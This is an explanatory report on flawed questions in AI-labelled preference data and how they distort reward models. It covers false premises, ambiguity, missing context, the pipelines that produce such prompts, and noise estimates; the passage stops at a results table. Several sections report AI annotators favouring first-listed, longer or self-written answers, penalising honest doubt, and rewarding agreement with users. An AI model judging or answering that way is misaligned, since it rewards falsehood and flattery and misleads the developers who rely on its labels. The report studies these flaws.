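# Flawed questions in AI-labelled preference data and their effect on reward models

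## What is a flawed question, and how can it spoil a preference label?

Chat assistants learn part of their behaviour from comparisons. Developers collect two answers to the same prompt, an annotator marks the better one, and training on many of these marks produces a model that tends to give the preferred kind of answer. The annotator used to be a person but is now often another language model, which is cheaper and works at a much larger scale. A flawed question is a prompt that nobody can answer as it stands, because it assumes something untrue, can be read in several ways, leaves out necessary material, or asks for something nobody can know. Such prompts go through the same process as any other, and the mark on their answers may be wrong or mean very little.

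The question "Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs?" has a false premise, that tigers lay eggs. It comes from FalseQA, a collection of 2,365 such questions written by twenty people for *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested several language models on it. GPT-3 answered that tiger eggs are larger. A much smaller model, which they had trained on similar questions, answered that tigers don't lay eggs and chickens do. Suppose a third model compared these replies and picked GPT-3's, perhaps because it is direct and answers what the user asked. The resulting training example would label the false answer as the better one. The question and both replies are real, but Hu and colleagues did not run this comparison.

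### From prompt to policy

The tiger question, its two replies and the verdict form a preference pair, which is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The language model that gave the verdict and so supplied the preference label is called the AI annotator. Some annotators compare two answers directly. Others score each answer, and the developers build pairs from the scores. *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset for which GPT-4 saw four answers to a prompt and scored them all at once.

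Developers then train a reward model on many thousands of these pairs. It learns to give an answer a score that stands for its quality, and once trained it works without the annotator: it takes a prompt and an answer that appeared nowhere in the data and returns a number. The last model in the chain is the policy, the language model that developers train to produce answers the reward model scores highly. (There is a shortcut called direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.)

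So the label on the tiger pair affects the policy only through the reward model. It slightly raises the reward model's score for the confident claim about tiger eggs and lowers its score for the correction. One pair in a large dataset will hardly matter. But if many pairs push the same way, the reward model may learn to score answers that accept a false premise above answers that correct it. The policy would then learn to accept false premises that no annotator ever looked at.

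The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and two answers A and B, with r standing for the reward, it assumes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

The chance that the annotator prefers A to B is a logistic function of A's reward minus B's reward. The logistic function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it is three points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the labels in the data likely under this formula, mostly by raising the reward margin, which is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's reward.

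The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to both leaves the probability unchanged. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) makes a similar point about the data, noting that a pair records that one answer is better than another but not what makes an answer good in an absolute sense. Losing that information is tolerable for ordinary prompts but a problem for flawed ones, because two worthless answers still yield one "chosen" answer, and the reward model cannot distinguish that pair from one that contains an excellent answer.

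### The kinds of flawed question

A false-premise question takes something untrue for granted. Hu and colleagues define it by separating what a question asks from what it assumes. "How many eyes does the sun have?" asks for a number and assumes that the sun has eyes. "Does the sun have eyes?" is fine because it doesn't make that assumption and can be answered with "no".

The best reply to a false-premise question corrects the premise and gives the information the user probably needed. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) includes the example of a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, when she actually joined the majority. One reply invents a reason for her dissent. Another refuses to discuss the matter without a case citation, which avoids stating anything false but leaves the user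 believing that she dissented. The best reply says that she didn't dissent and names the four justices who did.

The refusal and the correction are both abstentions, meaning that they decline to answer the question as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for this behaviour, uses the word just as broadly, for anything from "I don't know" to a detailed reply that answers part of the question. A rule like "prefer the answer that abstains" therefore wouldn't help an annotator choose between the two.

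An underspecified question has several reasonable readings that call for different answers. The answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Atlanta if the user means the US state and Tbilisi if they mean the country. The best reply is probably to give both, since that takes only one line. If each reading needs a long answer, it is better to ask the user which one they meant.

An incomplete question lacks material it needs, such as a passage, number or file. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner whose vet prescribed 5 mg/kg of Prednisone and who asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner left out. A good reply explains that the dose is 5 mg for each kilogram and asks for the weight. They call this kind of missing detail "underspecified context"; their "underspecified intent" is closer to the Georgia case. Incomplete questions are easy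 to make on purpose. For part of their benchmark, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

Some gaps in a question are minor. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) calls the prompt "Create a sentence using five synonyms" unanswerable without a target word, which seems too strict. A sensible writer would pick a word, mention the choice and write the sentence. The paper's rewriting model did much the same when it filled in "happy". Guessing a word does the user no harm, unlike guessing a dog's weight, which might do a good deal.

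The remaining questions are unanswerable for other reasons, mostly because nobody knows the answer. "On what date will the next major earthquake hit Tokyo?" contains no falsehood, and no detail from the user would make it answerable. The best reply says that nobody can predict the date and gives what seismologists can estimate, such as long-run probabilities. Some questions fit more than one category. Lee and colleagues also quote "How to use corkscrew to chop the vegetables?", which could be classed as a false premise or an impossible task. Either way, a useful reply says that a corkscrew won't work and suggests a knife.

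### Three ways for a label to fail

A flawed question can still produce a good label. If a question assumes that tigers lay eggs and the annotator picks the reply that says they don't, the label is right and the pair is useful. The quality of the label depends a lot on which two answers are in the pair.

A label is wrong when the annotator prefers the worse of two answers, as in the opening example. This can happen, but it isn't typical. In the multiple-choice tests of *XYBench* (2026), models had to choose the more helpful of two replies to a question based on a misconception. They overwhelmingly chose the reply that addressed the misconception on questions from Stack Exchange and Stack Overflow, and largely did so on a hand-curated set with controls for length.

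Some wrong labels can still be expected, because an ordinary annotator sees only the prompt and the answers and has to notice the false premise unaided. The judge in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) has an easier task. Its instructions state both the false presupposition and the correct information, so it only has to check whether the answer deals with them. Without that help, models differ widely in how often they reject false presuppositions. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) reports that a GPT model did so 84% of the time, a Llama model 50% and a Mistral model 2%. Those figures are for answering questions, not for judging other models' answers, but a model that accepts a false premise when answering seems unlikely to catch it reliably when judging.

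The annotator's grading rules can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make an AI annotator favour agreement with the user. They then trained a small policy on that annotator's grades. The policy showed about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement when the rules stressed these values than when they played them down. The effect is modest and comes from a single model and from values the researchers chose because they looked risky.

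Human choices don't reliably define the right label either. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people became less likely to prefer a truthful answer to a flattering one as the misconceptions got harder. The right label has to be the one a careful judge who knows the relevant facts would choose.

When neither answer is better, the label is arbitrary. The tiger question can also cause this problem. Besides GPT-3, Hu and colleagues asked three other large models. One replied that tiger eggs are smaller than chicken eggs, another that they are the same size, and the third "Yes". The four replies make six possible preference pairs, and it is hard to see what the correct label would be for any of them. Lee and colleagues give a simpler example from their preference data, in which the question is "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?" although the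 prompt contains no needle or monkey, and the two answers are 2 cm and 2.5 cm.

Because the format requires a winner, annotators must choose even when they have no clear preference. Lee and colleagues, who had people check a small sample of pairs, instructed them to choose the slightly better answer even if both were equally poor. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists such forced choices among the failures of human annotation, because a rating forced from an unsure person may reflect no preference at all, and recommends a "cannot judge" option. An AI annotator's choice may depend on something as trivial as the order of the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested this with pairs of similar answers, made by running GPT-3.5 twice on the same question, and found that most of the AI annotators of that time favoured whichever answer came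 first.

If one answer to the Georgia question says Atlanta, the other says Tbilisi and the annotator marks Atlanta, the label is correct if the user meant the US state but wrong if they meant the country. Differences of taste can similarly make a label right for only some users, even when the question is sound. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long.

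AI annotators do worse on pairs that people might disagree about. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build a large preference dataset with human and AI labels, a language model working alone matched the human label on 75% of the uncontroversial pairs and 63% of the potentially controversial ones. The paper also reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant features, such as the format of the text. The annotator gave better labels when told in advance what kind of answer the pair called for.

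Researchers usually call all of this label noise, a term that covers both labels that differ from those a careful, informed judge would give and labels that are arbitrary because no better answer exists. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines noise as the chance that the recorded preference differs from the true one. This definition fits the tiger pair from the opening, where there is a true preference and the annotator missed it. It doesn't fit the needle pair, which has no true winner, and it fits the Georgia pair only after somebody has settled which Georgia the user meant.

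The same remedy also has different effects on the three pairs. Swapping chosen and rejected repairs the tiger pair, replaces one arbitrary needle label with another, and changes which users the Georgia label is wrong for. If more annotators vote on the needle pair, their votes should split roughly evenly unless they share a habit such as favouring the first answer, and an even split would at least be a warning. On the tiger pair, ten annotators with the same false belief will agree on the wrong label and make it look more reliable. On the Georgia pair, a vote measures which reading is more popular.

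Label noise can be random or instance-dependent. Random noise gives every label the same probability of error, while the error rate of instance-dependent noise varies with the prompt and the answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) studied random noise by taking a dataset with human labels, swapping chosen and rejected at random in up to half of the pairs, and training reward models on the result. Pan and colleagues argue that real preference data mostly has instance-dependent noise, since complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Flawed questions fit that description well, because their bad labels are concentrated in recognisable types of prompt. If the annotator tends to prefer answers that go along with the flaw, the errors will also favour the same kind of answer, which random swapping does not reproduce.

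## How do flawed questions get into machine-generated data, and how common are they?

A preference dataset needs tens of thousands of prompts, and its builders rarely write them by hand. They ask language models to write new prompts or rewrite old ones, and take others from shared chats and existing tests. Each source can introduce flawed questions in somewhat different ways.

### Models that write instructions

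Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write its own training tasks. They started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six by people and two from its own earlier output, and had it add new ones. In a separate step, GPT-3 wrote an input (such as a sentence to correct) and an output for each instruction. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

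Writing the instruction and the input separately can easily produce an incomplete question. GPT-3 may write an instruction that refers to a passage and then supply no passage, or the wrong sort of text. About 44% of the examples have an empty input, but often none is needed, as with "write an essay about school safety". The filters mostly dealt with form. They dropped instructions that were very short, very long or too similar to existing ones, and outputs that only repeated the input. As a crude check for missing material, they also dropped instructions containing words like "image" or "graph", because a text-only model usually can't process what such instructions refer to.

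One author then checked 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one example each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was acceptable in 58%. All three were right in 54%. The prompt itself was therefore flawed in 21% to 29% of the examples, depending on how much the bad instructions and bad inputs overlapped. With only 200 examples, the share of bad inputs could easily be off by five or six percentage points.

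Some of these prompts are not flawed questions, because a prompt with an unsuitable input can still be answerable. The auditor was also sometimes lenient. The paper's examples of valid tasks include an instruction to compose an email and send it to a friend, but a text model can't send email. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, so a current model should write far fewer bad prompts. The audit is therefore good evidence that models write flawed questions, but weak evidence of how often they do so now. The audited data also had only one output per example and no preference labels.

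### Models that make instructions harder

A second method, Evol-Instruct, makes existing instructions more difficult. *WizardLM* (2023) started with the 52,000 instructions of Alpaca, a dataset built with Self-Instruct, and had ChatGPT rewrite them in four rounds. In each round, ChatGPT received one of six requests at random. Five were for a harder version, for example one that adds a constraint, requires more steps of reasoning or complicates the input. The sixth was for a new, rarer prompt in the same field. The researchers ended up with 250,000 instructions.

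The request to add a constraint limits ChatGPT to 10 to 20 extra words and requires the prompt to stay reasonable. But several reasonable additions can together make a prompt impossible to answer. Suppose the starting prompt is "List three mammals". One round could change it to "List three mammals that lay eggs", which is harder but can be answered with the platypus and two echidna species. Another round could require that the animals live wild in Europe. No such animals exist, so the prompt now has a false premise that neither addition alone would have created.

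The researchers used four rules to filter out failed rewrites. They rejected a rewrite if ChatGPT judged that it added nothing to the original, if it copied phrases from the rewriting request, or if the answer to it consisted only of punctuation and very common words. The fourth rule, which matters most for flawed questions, rejected a rewrite if ChatGPT's answer contained the word "sorry" and was shorter than 80 words, which they took as a sign that ChatGPT was struggling with it.

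This rule tends to remove the flawed questions that ChatGPT corrected and keep the ones it answered as asked. It discards the question about European mammals if ChatGPT replies "Sorry, no mammal in Europe lays eggs", but keeps it if ChatGPT lists the hedgehog, the badger and the otter. Some questions that ChatGPT corrected will also survive, because the rule allows corrections that are long or contain no apology. Still, a dataset builder who reuses these prompts is likely to get questions that at least one model has already answered without correcting the flaw.

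### Missing context and deliberate tricks

Questions taken from real conversations can also be flawed because they lack context. For example, "now make it shorter" is incomplete without the earlier messages. Using only the first message of each conversation helps, although that message may refer to an attached file. Dataset builders can also make questions incomplete by truncating long prompts to fit a length limit instead of leaving them out.

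But cutting text off doesn't always produce an incomplete question. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested models on 50 medical conversations after automatically deleting the second half of the user's last message. The author checked the results and warns that such cuts can remove the request itself or leave a prompt that a model can still answer well. These were test prompts, not preference data, but the same applies to both, so a builder can't estimate the number of incomplete questions just by counting truncated prompts.

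Some flawed questions are deliberate. FalseQA, the source of the question about tigers' eggs, is a collection of them. Hu and colleagues first thought up 29 false-premise questions and sorted them into eight types of error. Twenty annotators, given a word and a short sentence for inspiration, then wrote questions with obvious false premises, keeping a balance between the types. The most common type in the finished dataset gives something a property it doesn't have, as in "How long has the Sun been transparent?" Another asks for an item beyond the end of a list, such as China's 50th largest province.

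The annotators then changed each question as little as possible to make its premise true. For example, "List a software that is developed by Edison" became "List a software that is developed by Bill Gates". Because the two versions differ in little besides the premise, a model can't rely on the style of wording to spot the false one. The annotators also explained what was wrong with each original question. FalseQA is therefore useful for teaching a model to correct false premises, but it represents users' questions poorly, because the researchers planned its mix of errors and few people would sincerely ask questions like how far a fish can walk on the street.

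### UltraFeedback as a worked case

UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, combines all of these sources. Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets. They sampled 10,000 from Evol-Instruct and 10,000 from UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations. They took 20,000 from ShareGPT, a website where people post their chats with ChatGPT. The remaining 24,000 or so came from FLAN, which covers a large range of language tasks; FalseQA's training questions; and TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions from models.

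FalseQA's training split has 1,187 pairs of questions, each with one version that has a false premise and one that has a true premise. It contributes up to 1,187 false-premise questions to UltraFeedback, just under 2% of the prompts, whether or not the researchers also took the corrected versions. (The tiger question isn't one of them, because it belongs to the test split.) Flawed questions in TruthfulQA are harder to count, because a question like "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" may mislead people but is still answerable.

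This 2% includes only the flawed questions that the researchers added knowingly. The 10,000 Evol-Instruct prompts were filtered by the "sorry" rule, which tends to keep questions whose flaws ChatGPT missed. UltraFeedback contains only single exchanges, so any ShareGPT message that relied on an earlier one would have lost its context. FLAN may add more, since Hu and colleagues point out that well-known question-answering benchmarks contain unanswerable questions, mostly because the accompanying text lacks the necessary information. Nobody seems to have counted how many prompts from these larger sources are flawed.

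For each prompt, Cui and colleagues picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected an answer from each. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models with 7 billion parameters. It also included the version of ChatGPT that had rewritten and filtered the Evol-Instruct prompts, so ChatGPT could be asked to answer a flawed question it had failed to filter out. Variety in the pool raises the chance that at least one of the four answers points out the flaw, so that GPT-4 has a good answer to reward.

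GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using written criteria for each score and adding a short justification. The researchers averaged the four scores to train their main reward model. They included FalseQA and TruthfulQA to test truthfulness, so flawed questions in this part of the data are meant to produce useful labels.

When an annotator's scores on several criteria are averaged, the preferred answer can depend on whether the annotator detects a flaw in the question. Suppose one answer accepts a false premise and another corrects it. An annotator that detects the false premise might give the first answer 5 for instruction-following but only 1 or 2 on the other criteria, and the correction 3 for instruction-following and 5 on the others. The correction then has a much higher average. An annotator that misses the false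 premise has no reason to mark the first answer down on anything, so the correction loses because it didn't do what the user asked. The wording of the criteria could also count against the correction. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a model to score answers on similar aspects. Under its instruction-following template, the model rates how well a text "fulfills the task requirements", with no exception for tasks that can't be fulfilled. The honesty template counts a refusal to answer as a sign of uncertainty, so an answer that declines should be less likely to lose points there.

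The last step turns four scored answers into a pair. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a popular version of UltraFeedback in which the highest-scoring answer is labelled chosen and a random one of the other three is labelled rejected. This version has about 61,000 training pairs, close to one for every prompt in the original. The pair doesn't show whether the chosen answer scored 5 or 2, so a builder looking for questions that got no good answers would have to check for prompts with four low scores before this step.

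### How common they are

There appears to be no published count of unanswerable or incomplete prompts in an AI-labelled preference dataset. The Self-Instruct audit covers instruction data from a much weaker model, and the 2% in UltraFeedback is a minimum set by the researchers' choice of sources. For questions that people ask sincerely, Hu and colleagues mention 8,400 Reddit questions collected by Min and others (2022), in which annotators marked false premises in 25%. Hu and colleagues also say that false-premise questions rarely appear in natural text. Both claims can be true if people seldom ask questions as absurd as one about the sun's eyes but often get something wrong about a subject they don't know well. If so, a prompt set taken from real users could contain many more false premises than a quick read would reveal, because it might take an expert to notice them.

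Estimates of label noise are easier to find. Pan and colleagues give the following estimates for five public datasets to motivate a training method that leaves out suspect examples.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
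| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The ratio is the number of flagged samples divided by the total. The flags come from Cleanlab, an open-source library for finding likely label errors. Typically, a classifier is trained on one part of the data and predicts the labels of the rest, and Cleanlab flags a sample when the classifier confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. No person checks whether the recorded label is wrong. Pan and colleagues give few details of how they ran the library, although the ratio depends heavily on how good the classifier is.

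The two very high figures probably reflect the method as much as the data. Pan and colleagues train their reward models on single answers labelled good or bad, not on pairs. They have 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. That is about twice the 161,000 training entries that *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports for Anthropic's dialogue data, which suggests that Pan and colleagues split each pair into two separately labelled answers. If they did, a decent answer that lost to a better one would be labelled bad, and the classifier could rightly disagree with that label even though the person who compared the two answers made no mistake.

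Even a perfect noise estimate would count wrong labels rather than flawed questions, since a sound question can be labelled wrongly and a flawed one correctly. The method is also likely to miss the bad labels that flawed questions produce. When neither answer is better, as with the needle in the monkey's ear, the classifier should have low confidence in its prediction, so it won't flag the label. When the annotator regularly prefers answers that accept a false premise, the classifier can learn to predict that preference and leave the wrong labels unflagged. It may then flag the few correct ones.

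Other ways of measuring noise give very different results for the same dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared UltraFeedback's labels with the scores of a separately trained reward model and found that they agreed about 75% of the time. The remaining 25% or so is four times the share that Cleanlab flagged. One reason the paper gives is that GPT-4 often gave both answers in a pair the same score. Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, and found that it matched the majority of three annotators 69% of the time, with ties allowed. Gao and colleagues collected earlier results in which AI annotators disagreed with the reference labels on 15–34% of the pairs in one chat benchmark. People disagreed on 19–37% of the pairs in the same benchmark, so these figures partly reflect how hard the comparisons are.

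To estimate how common flawed questions are, someone would have to read a random sample of prompts without seeing the answers and mark which ones can be answered as written. This wouldn't take much work for obvious flaws. If about 5% of the prompts were flawed, a sample of 1,000 would estimate the rate to within about 1.5 percentage points.

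## How does an AI annotator label answers to a flawed question?

To label a pair of answers to a flawed question well, an AI annotator has to notice the flaw, work out what a good reply would look like, and compare both answers with that. A model can fail at any of these steps and still return a label in the correct format.

It would help if the annotator declined to label pairs it had no basis for judging. However, medical models often answer when they should abstain, and according to *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), it remains unclear whether an AI judge can detect when it lacks grounds for a reliable verdict.

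### Falling back on style

Suppose an AI annotator has to choose between "2 cm" and "2.5 cm" as the length of a needle that doesn't exist. The content gives it no reason to prefer either, but one answer still comes first, and answers longer than these can also differ in length, layout and tone. Early AI annotators often favoured whichever answer came first. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which AI annotators preferred longer answers and answers they had written themselves, and *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) mentions a bias towards visually appealing text. These biases matter less when one answer is plainly better, because the difference in content can outweigh them.

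Malaviya and colleagues tested what happens when the annotator gets the missing information. They took 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets and kept the 1,881 that three language models all classified as needing more context. The models then generated up to ten follow-up questions for each query, each with a set of possible answers. For "How long will it take for a child to speak with therapy?", the follow-ups cover the diagnosis, the child's age and the frequency of the therapy. GPT-4o picked one answer to each follow-up so that the answers together described one plausible user. Human reviewers checked a sample of 154 queries and rated about 76% of the follow-up questions as important.

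Five AI annotators then compared answers from three pairs of models, and people compared a smaller sample. In the ordinary setting, neither the models nor the annotators received the follow-ups. In the second, only the annotators received them. In the third, the models also received them before writing their answers.

With the context, agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among the AI annotators and by 3 to 9 points among people, though only one of the increases among people was statistically significant. The agreement score is the average share of annotators who sided with the majority, so it can be high even when labels are random. Five annotators tossing coins would score about 69%, since at least three must agree. The AI annotators scored between 64% and 73% without the context, so many of their labels may have been close to random, although votes for a tie complicate the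 comparison.

The annotators also explained each choice, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into those about content and those about surface features such as tone, formatting and length. Context reduced the share of surface explanations by 5 to 7 percentage points. An annotator's stated reason may not be what decided its verdict, so this is weaker evidence than the change in agreement.

Giving the AI annotators the context also changed which model they favoured. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash both answered without the context. The annotators favoured Gemini by 53% to 39% when they lacked the context too, but favoured GPT-4o by 54% to 46% when they had it. The favourite also changed in the other two pairs of models. In a preference dataset, such a change would swap the chosen and rejected answers in many pairs.

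Human annotators kept the same favourite in all three pairs until the models also had the context. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI annotators explicitly check whether an answer meets each listed condition, which magnifies small differences. Some of the changed rankings may therefore come from this checking rather than from a better understanding of what the user needed.

The AI annotators usually picked a winner even when they could call a tie. A majority of them called a tie in 6% to 8% of cases without context, and in fewer than 1% with context.

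These results are about missing information in general, because the researchers apply "underspecified" to much more than questions with several readings. GPT-4o classed 76% of the original 3,580 queries as open-ended, a category that includes sound requests for a summary. It classed 18% as incomplete and just under 2% as ambiguous, with some queries in more than one category. The study compared chat models and didn't train a reward model on the labels.

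### Marking down doubt

A good reply to an unanswerable question often has to admit uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduces EMBER, a benchmark that measures how such wording affects an AI judge. One part uses 2,000 answers to factual questions. People had already marked each answer as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added phrases of certainty or doubt, such as "I'm not sure", without changing the facts, and people checked the edits. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the edited answer, and decided whether the edited answer was correct.

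The other part has 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The judge had to choose between the two, and the researchers ran every comparison in both orders to cancel any preference for the first answer. The table gives each judge's accuracy before and after GPT-4o added expressions of doubt to the correct answer.

| Judge | Correct GPT-4 answers, plain | Same answers with doubt | Pairs, both answers plain | Pairs, doubt in the correct answer only |
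|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct answers when they expressed doubt, even though it had the reference answer to compare them with. Its accuracy on incorrect answers rose from 47% to 87%, because it was rejecting more answers of both kinds. The effect was smaller on answers by Newbing, another chatbot: accuracy on correct answers fell from 92.4% to 66.6%. Human judges were about 87% accurate on a sample of 100 answers, whether or not the answers expressed doubt.

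Most of the judges also marked down phrases like "very confidently", though much less than phrases of doubt. They gave the highest scores to answers with neither kind of phrase, so they were not simply rewarding confidence.

In another test, Llama-3-70B compared answers by GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, that share fell to 22.8%.

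EMBER's questions are sound, so the doubt expressed in its answers is unnecessary. But the right answer to a question about the date of the next Tokyo earthquake should express doubt, and a judge with the same bias against doubt would tend to choose a reply that names a date. The bias should affect corrections of false premises less, since pointing out that tigers don't lay eggs requires no hedging.

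All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a repeat with judges from 2025 or 2026. The effect is probably smaller now, because larger models were generally less affected. But GPT-4o was much more affected than the older GPT-4-turbo on the factual questions. Changing the judge's instructions helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem.

### Sharing the false belief

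An AI annotator that treats a false claim as true, such as that tigers lay eggs, can compare two answers carefully and still pick the wrong one. How often this happens depends partly on whether a model judges answers better than it writes them. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compares the two abilities using German questions about politics that contain false presuppositions. People had labelled earlier model answers to these questions as accepting the presupposition, not accepting it, or unclear. Three models were then given the answers, with the presupposition stated explicitly, and asked to label them using the same three categories.

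The models were mostly better at judging answers than at writing them. In one of the two datasets, Mistral-7B almost never rejected a question's presupposition when answering, but it gave the right verdict on just over 30% of the answers it judged, which is no better than guessing among three labels.

GPT-4o mostly misjudged answers to questions that it had also answered badly. When its verdict was wrong, its own answer had rejected the presupposition only 3% of the time in one dataset and 5% in the other, compared with 97% and 61% when its verdict was right. The same false belief could have caused both errors, but the judging task didn't strictly require knowledge of the subject, since a model can tell that an answer accepts a stated presupposition without knowing whether it is true. Llama-3-8B showed the reverse pattern and Mistral-7B a weak one, so the finding rests on a single model from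 2024.

A more recent judge did well when it only had to compare an answer with a stated claim. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), an AI judge decided whether each answer agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was neutral. It reached an F1 score of 0.93 on 397 answers, measured against the majority verdict of three people. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a system reports things it shouldn't and when it misses things it should report.)

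An ordinary preference annotator's instructions contain no such claim, but one of the answers may. If one reply points out that tigers don't lay eggs, the annotator only has to recognise that this is true. This may be why the models in *XYBench* mostly chose replies that addressed a misconception. An annotator is more likely to mislabel the pair if it shares the misconception strongly enough to treat the correction as a mistake.

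Telling the annotator the relevant facts in advance should help, within limits. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI judges that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They wrote 194 English prompts around recent slang and events that the judges were unlikely to know. Short explanations of the slang and events raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average. Similar explanations brought no consistent benefit on 779 prompts in four other languages, probably because most judges already understood the terms.

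The judges adapted less to new definitions of "unsafe". When the researchers changed the definition for the prompts in other languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although more than 15% should have changed under the new definitions. They followed the definitions more than twice as well when asked to sort prompts into classes "1" and "2", with no mention of safety.

Alloula and colleagues didn't test preference pairs, but their results give some reason to be cautious about detailed grading instructions. Telling an annotator to prefer replies that decline a flawed question may have little effect if it strongly tends to reward compliance. It might work better to ask a narrow question, such as whether a reply assumes that tigers lay eggs, and build the label from the annotator's response.

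### Settling on one reading

An annotator can take "Georgia" to mean the country even if it knows about the US state, and the label doesn't show that it chose between two readings.

Grading criteria can be ambiguous in the same way. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias, with criteria such as asymmetric coverage. A judge model has to choose one interpretation of these criteria to apply them. For a flawed question, the annotator may have to interpret both the question and the criterion. In the case of the dog that needs Prednisone, a reply that guesses the dog's weight could win if "helpful" means giving the owner a dose, but a reply that asks for the weight should win if "helpful" means giving advice that is safe to follow.

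AI annotators may share default assumptions about who is asking a question. Their errors would then cancel out less over many pairs than if they picked readings at random. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer queries without context and had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant the answers were to different users. The ratings suggested that the answers better suited people from Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Human ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly for income (0.28).

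The experiment measured the defaults of a model that writes answers. If the annotator has similar defaults, it will repeatedly reject answers that follow the less common reading. In some pairs, there may be no such answer to choose. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) shows replies from GPT-4 and Gemini to a question about football, and both assume the same meaning of the word. An annotator comparing them couldn't reward the other meaning.

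### Judging a clarifying question by where it leads

Asking the user which football they mean would solve this problem, but a clarifying question looks unfinished next to a complete answer. Its value only becomes clear after the user has replied and the model has answered again, and an annotator that compares single replies never sees those turns. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why chat models so often guess what the user meant. (The study *Diverging Preferences* found that AI judges do penalise requests for clarification.)

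Double-turn preferences are a proposed way to label a model's responses by what happens in later turns of the conversation. The method starts with questions for which people have recorded several acceptable answers. Each answer stands for a simulated user who expects it. If the model asks a clarifying question, another model writes each user's reply, and the first model then gives its final answer. A response's score is the share of simulated users who get the answer they expected.

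The Georgia question would have two simulated users, one expecting Atlanta and the other Tbilisi. The reply "Atlanta" satisfies one of them, so it scores 0.5. Asking "Do you mean the US state or the country?" scores 1 if both users then get the right capital. Asking "Do you want the current capital?" would probably get the same response from both users, so it should score no more than 0.5. The higher-scoring reply becomes the chosen one. If a clarifying question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, so that the policy doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

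In the main experiment, the researchers sampled six clarifying questions for each prompt and compared two ways of labelling them. The single-turn labels came from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies, and the double-turn labels came from the simulated conversations. The researchers then trained three small policies with DPO on each set of labels and measured how well the final answers matched those the users expected. The table gives the F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

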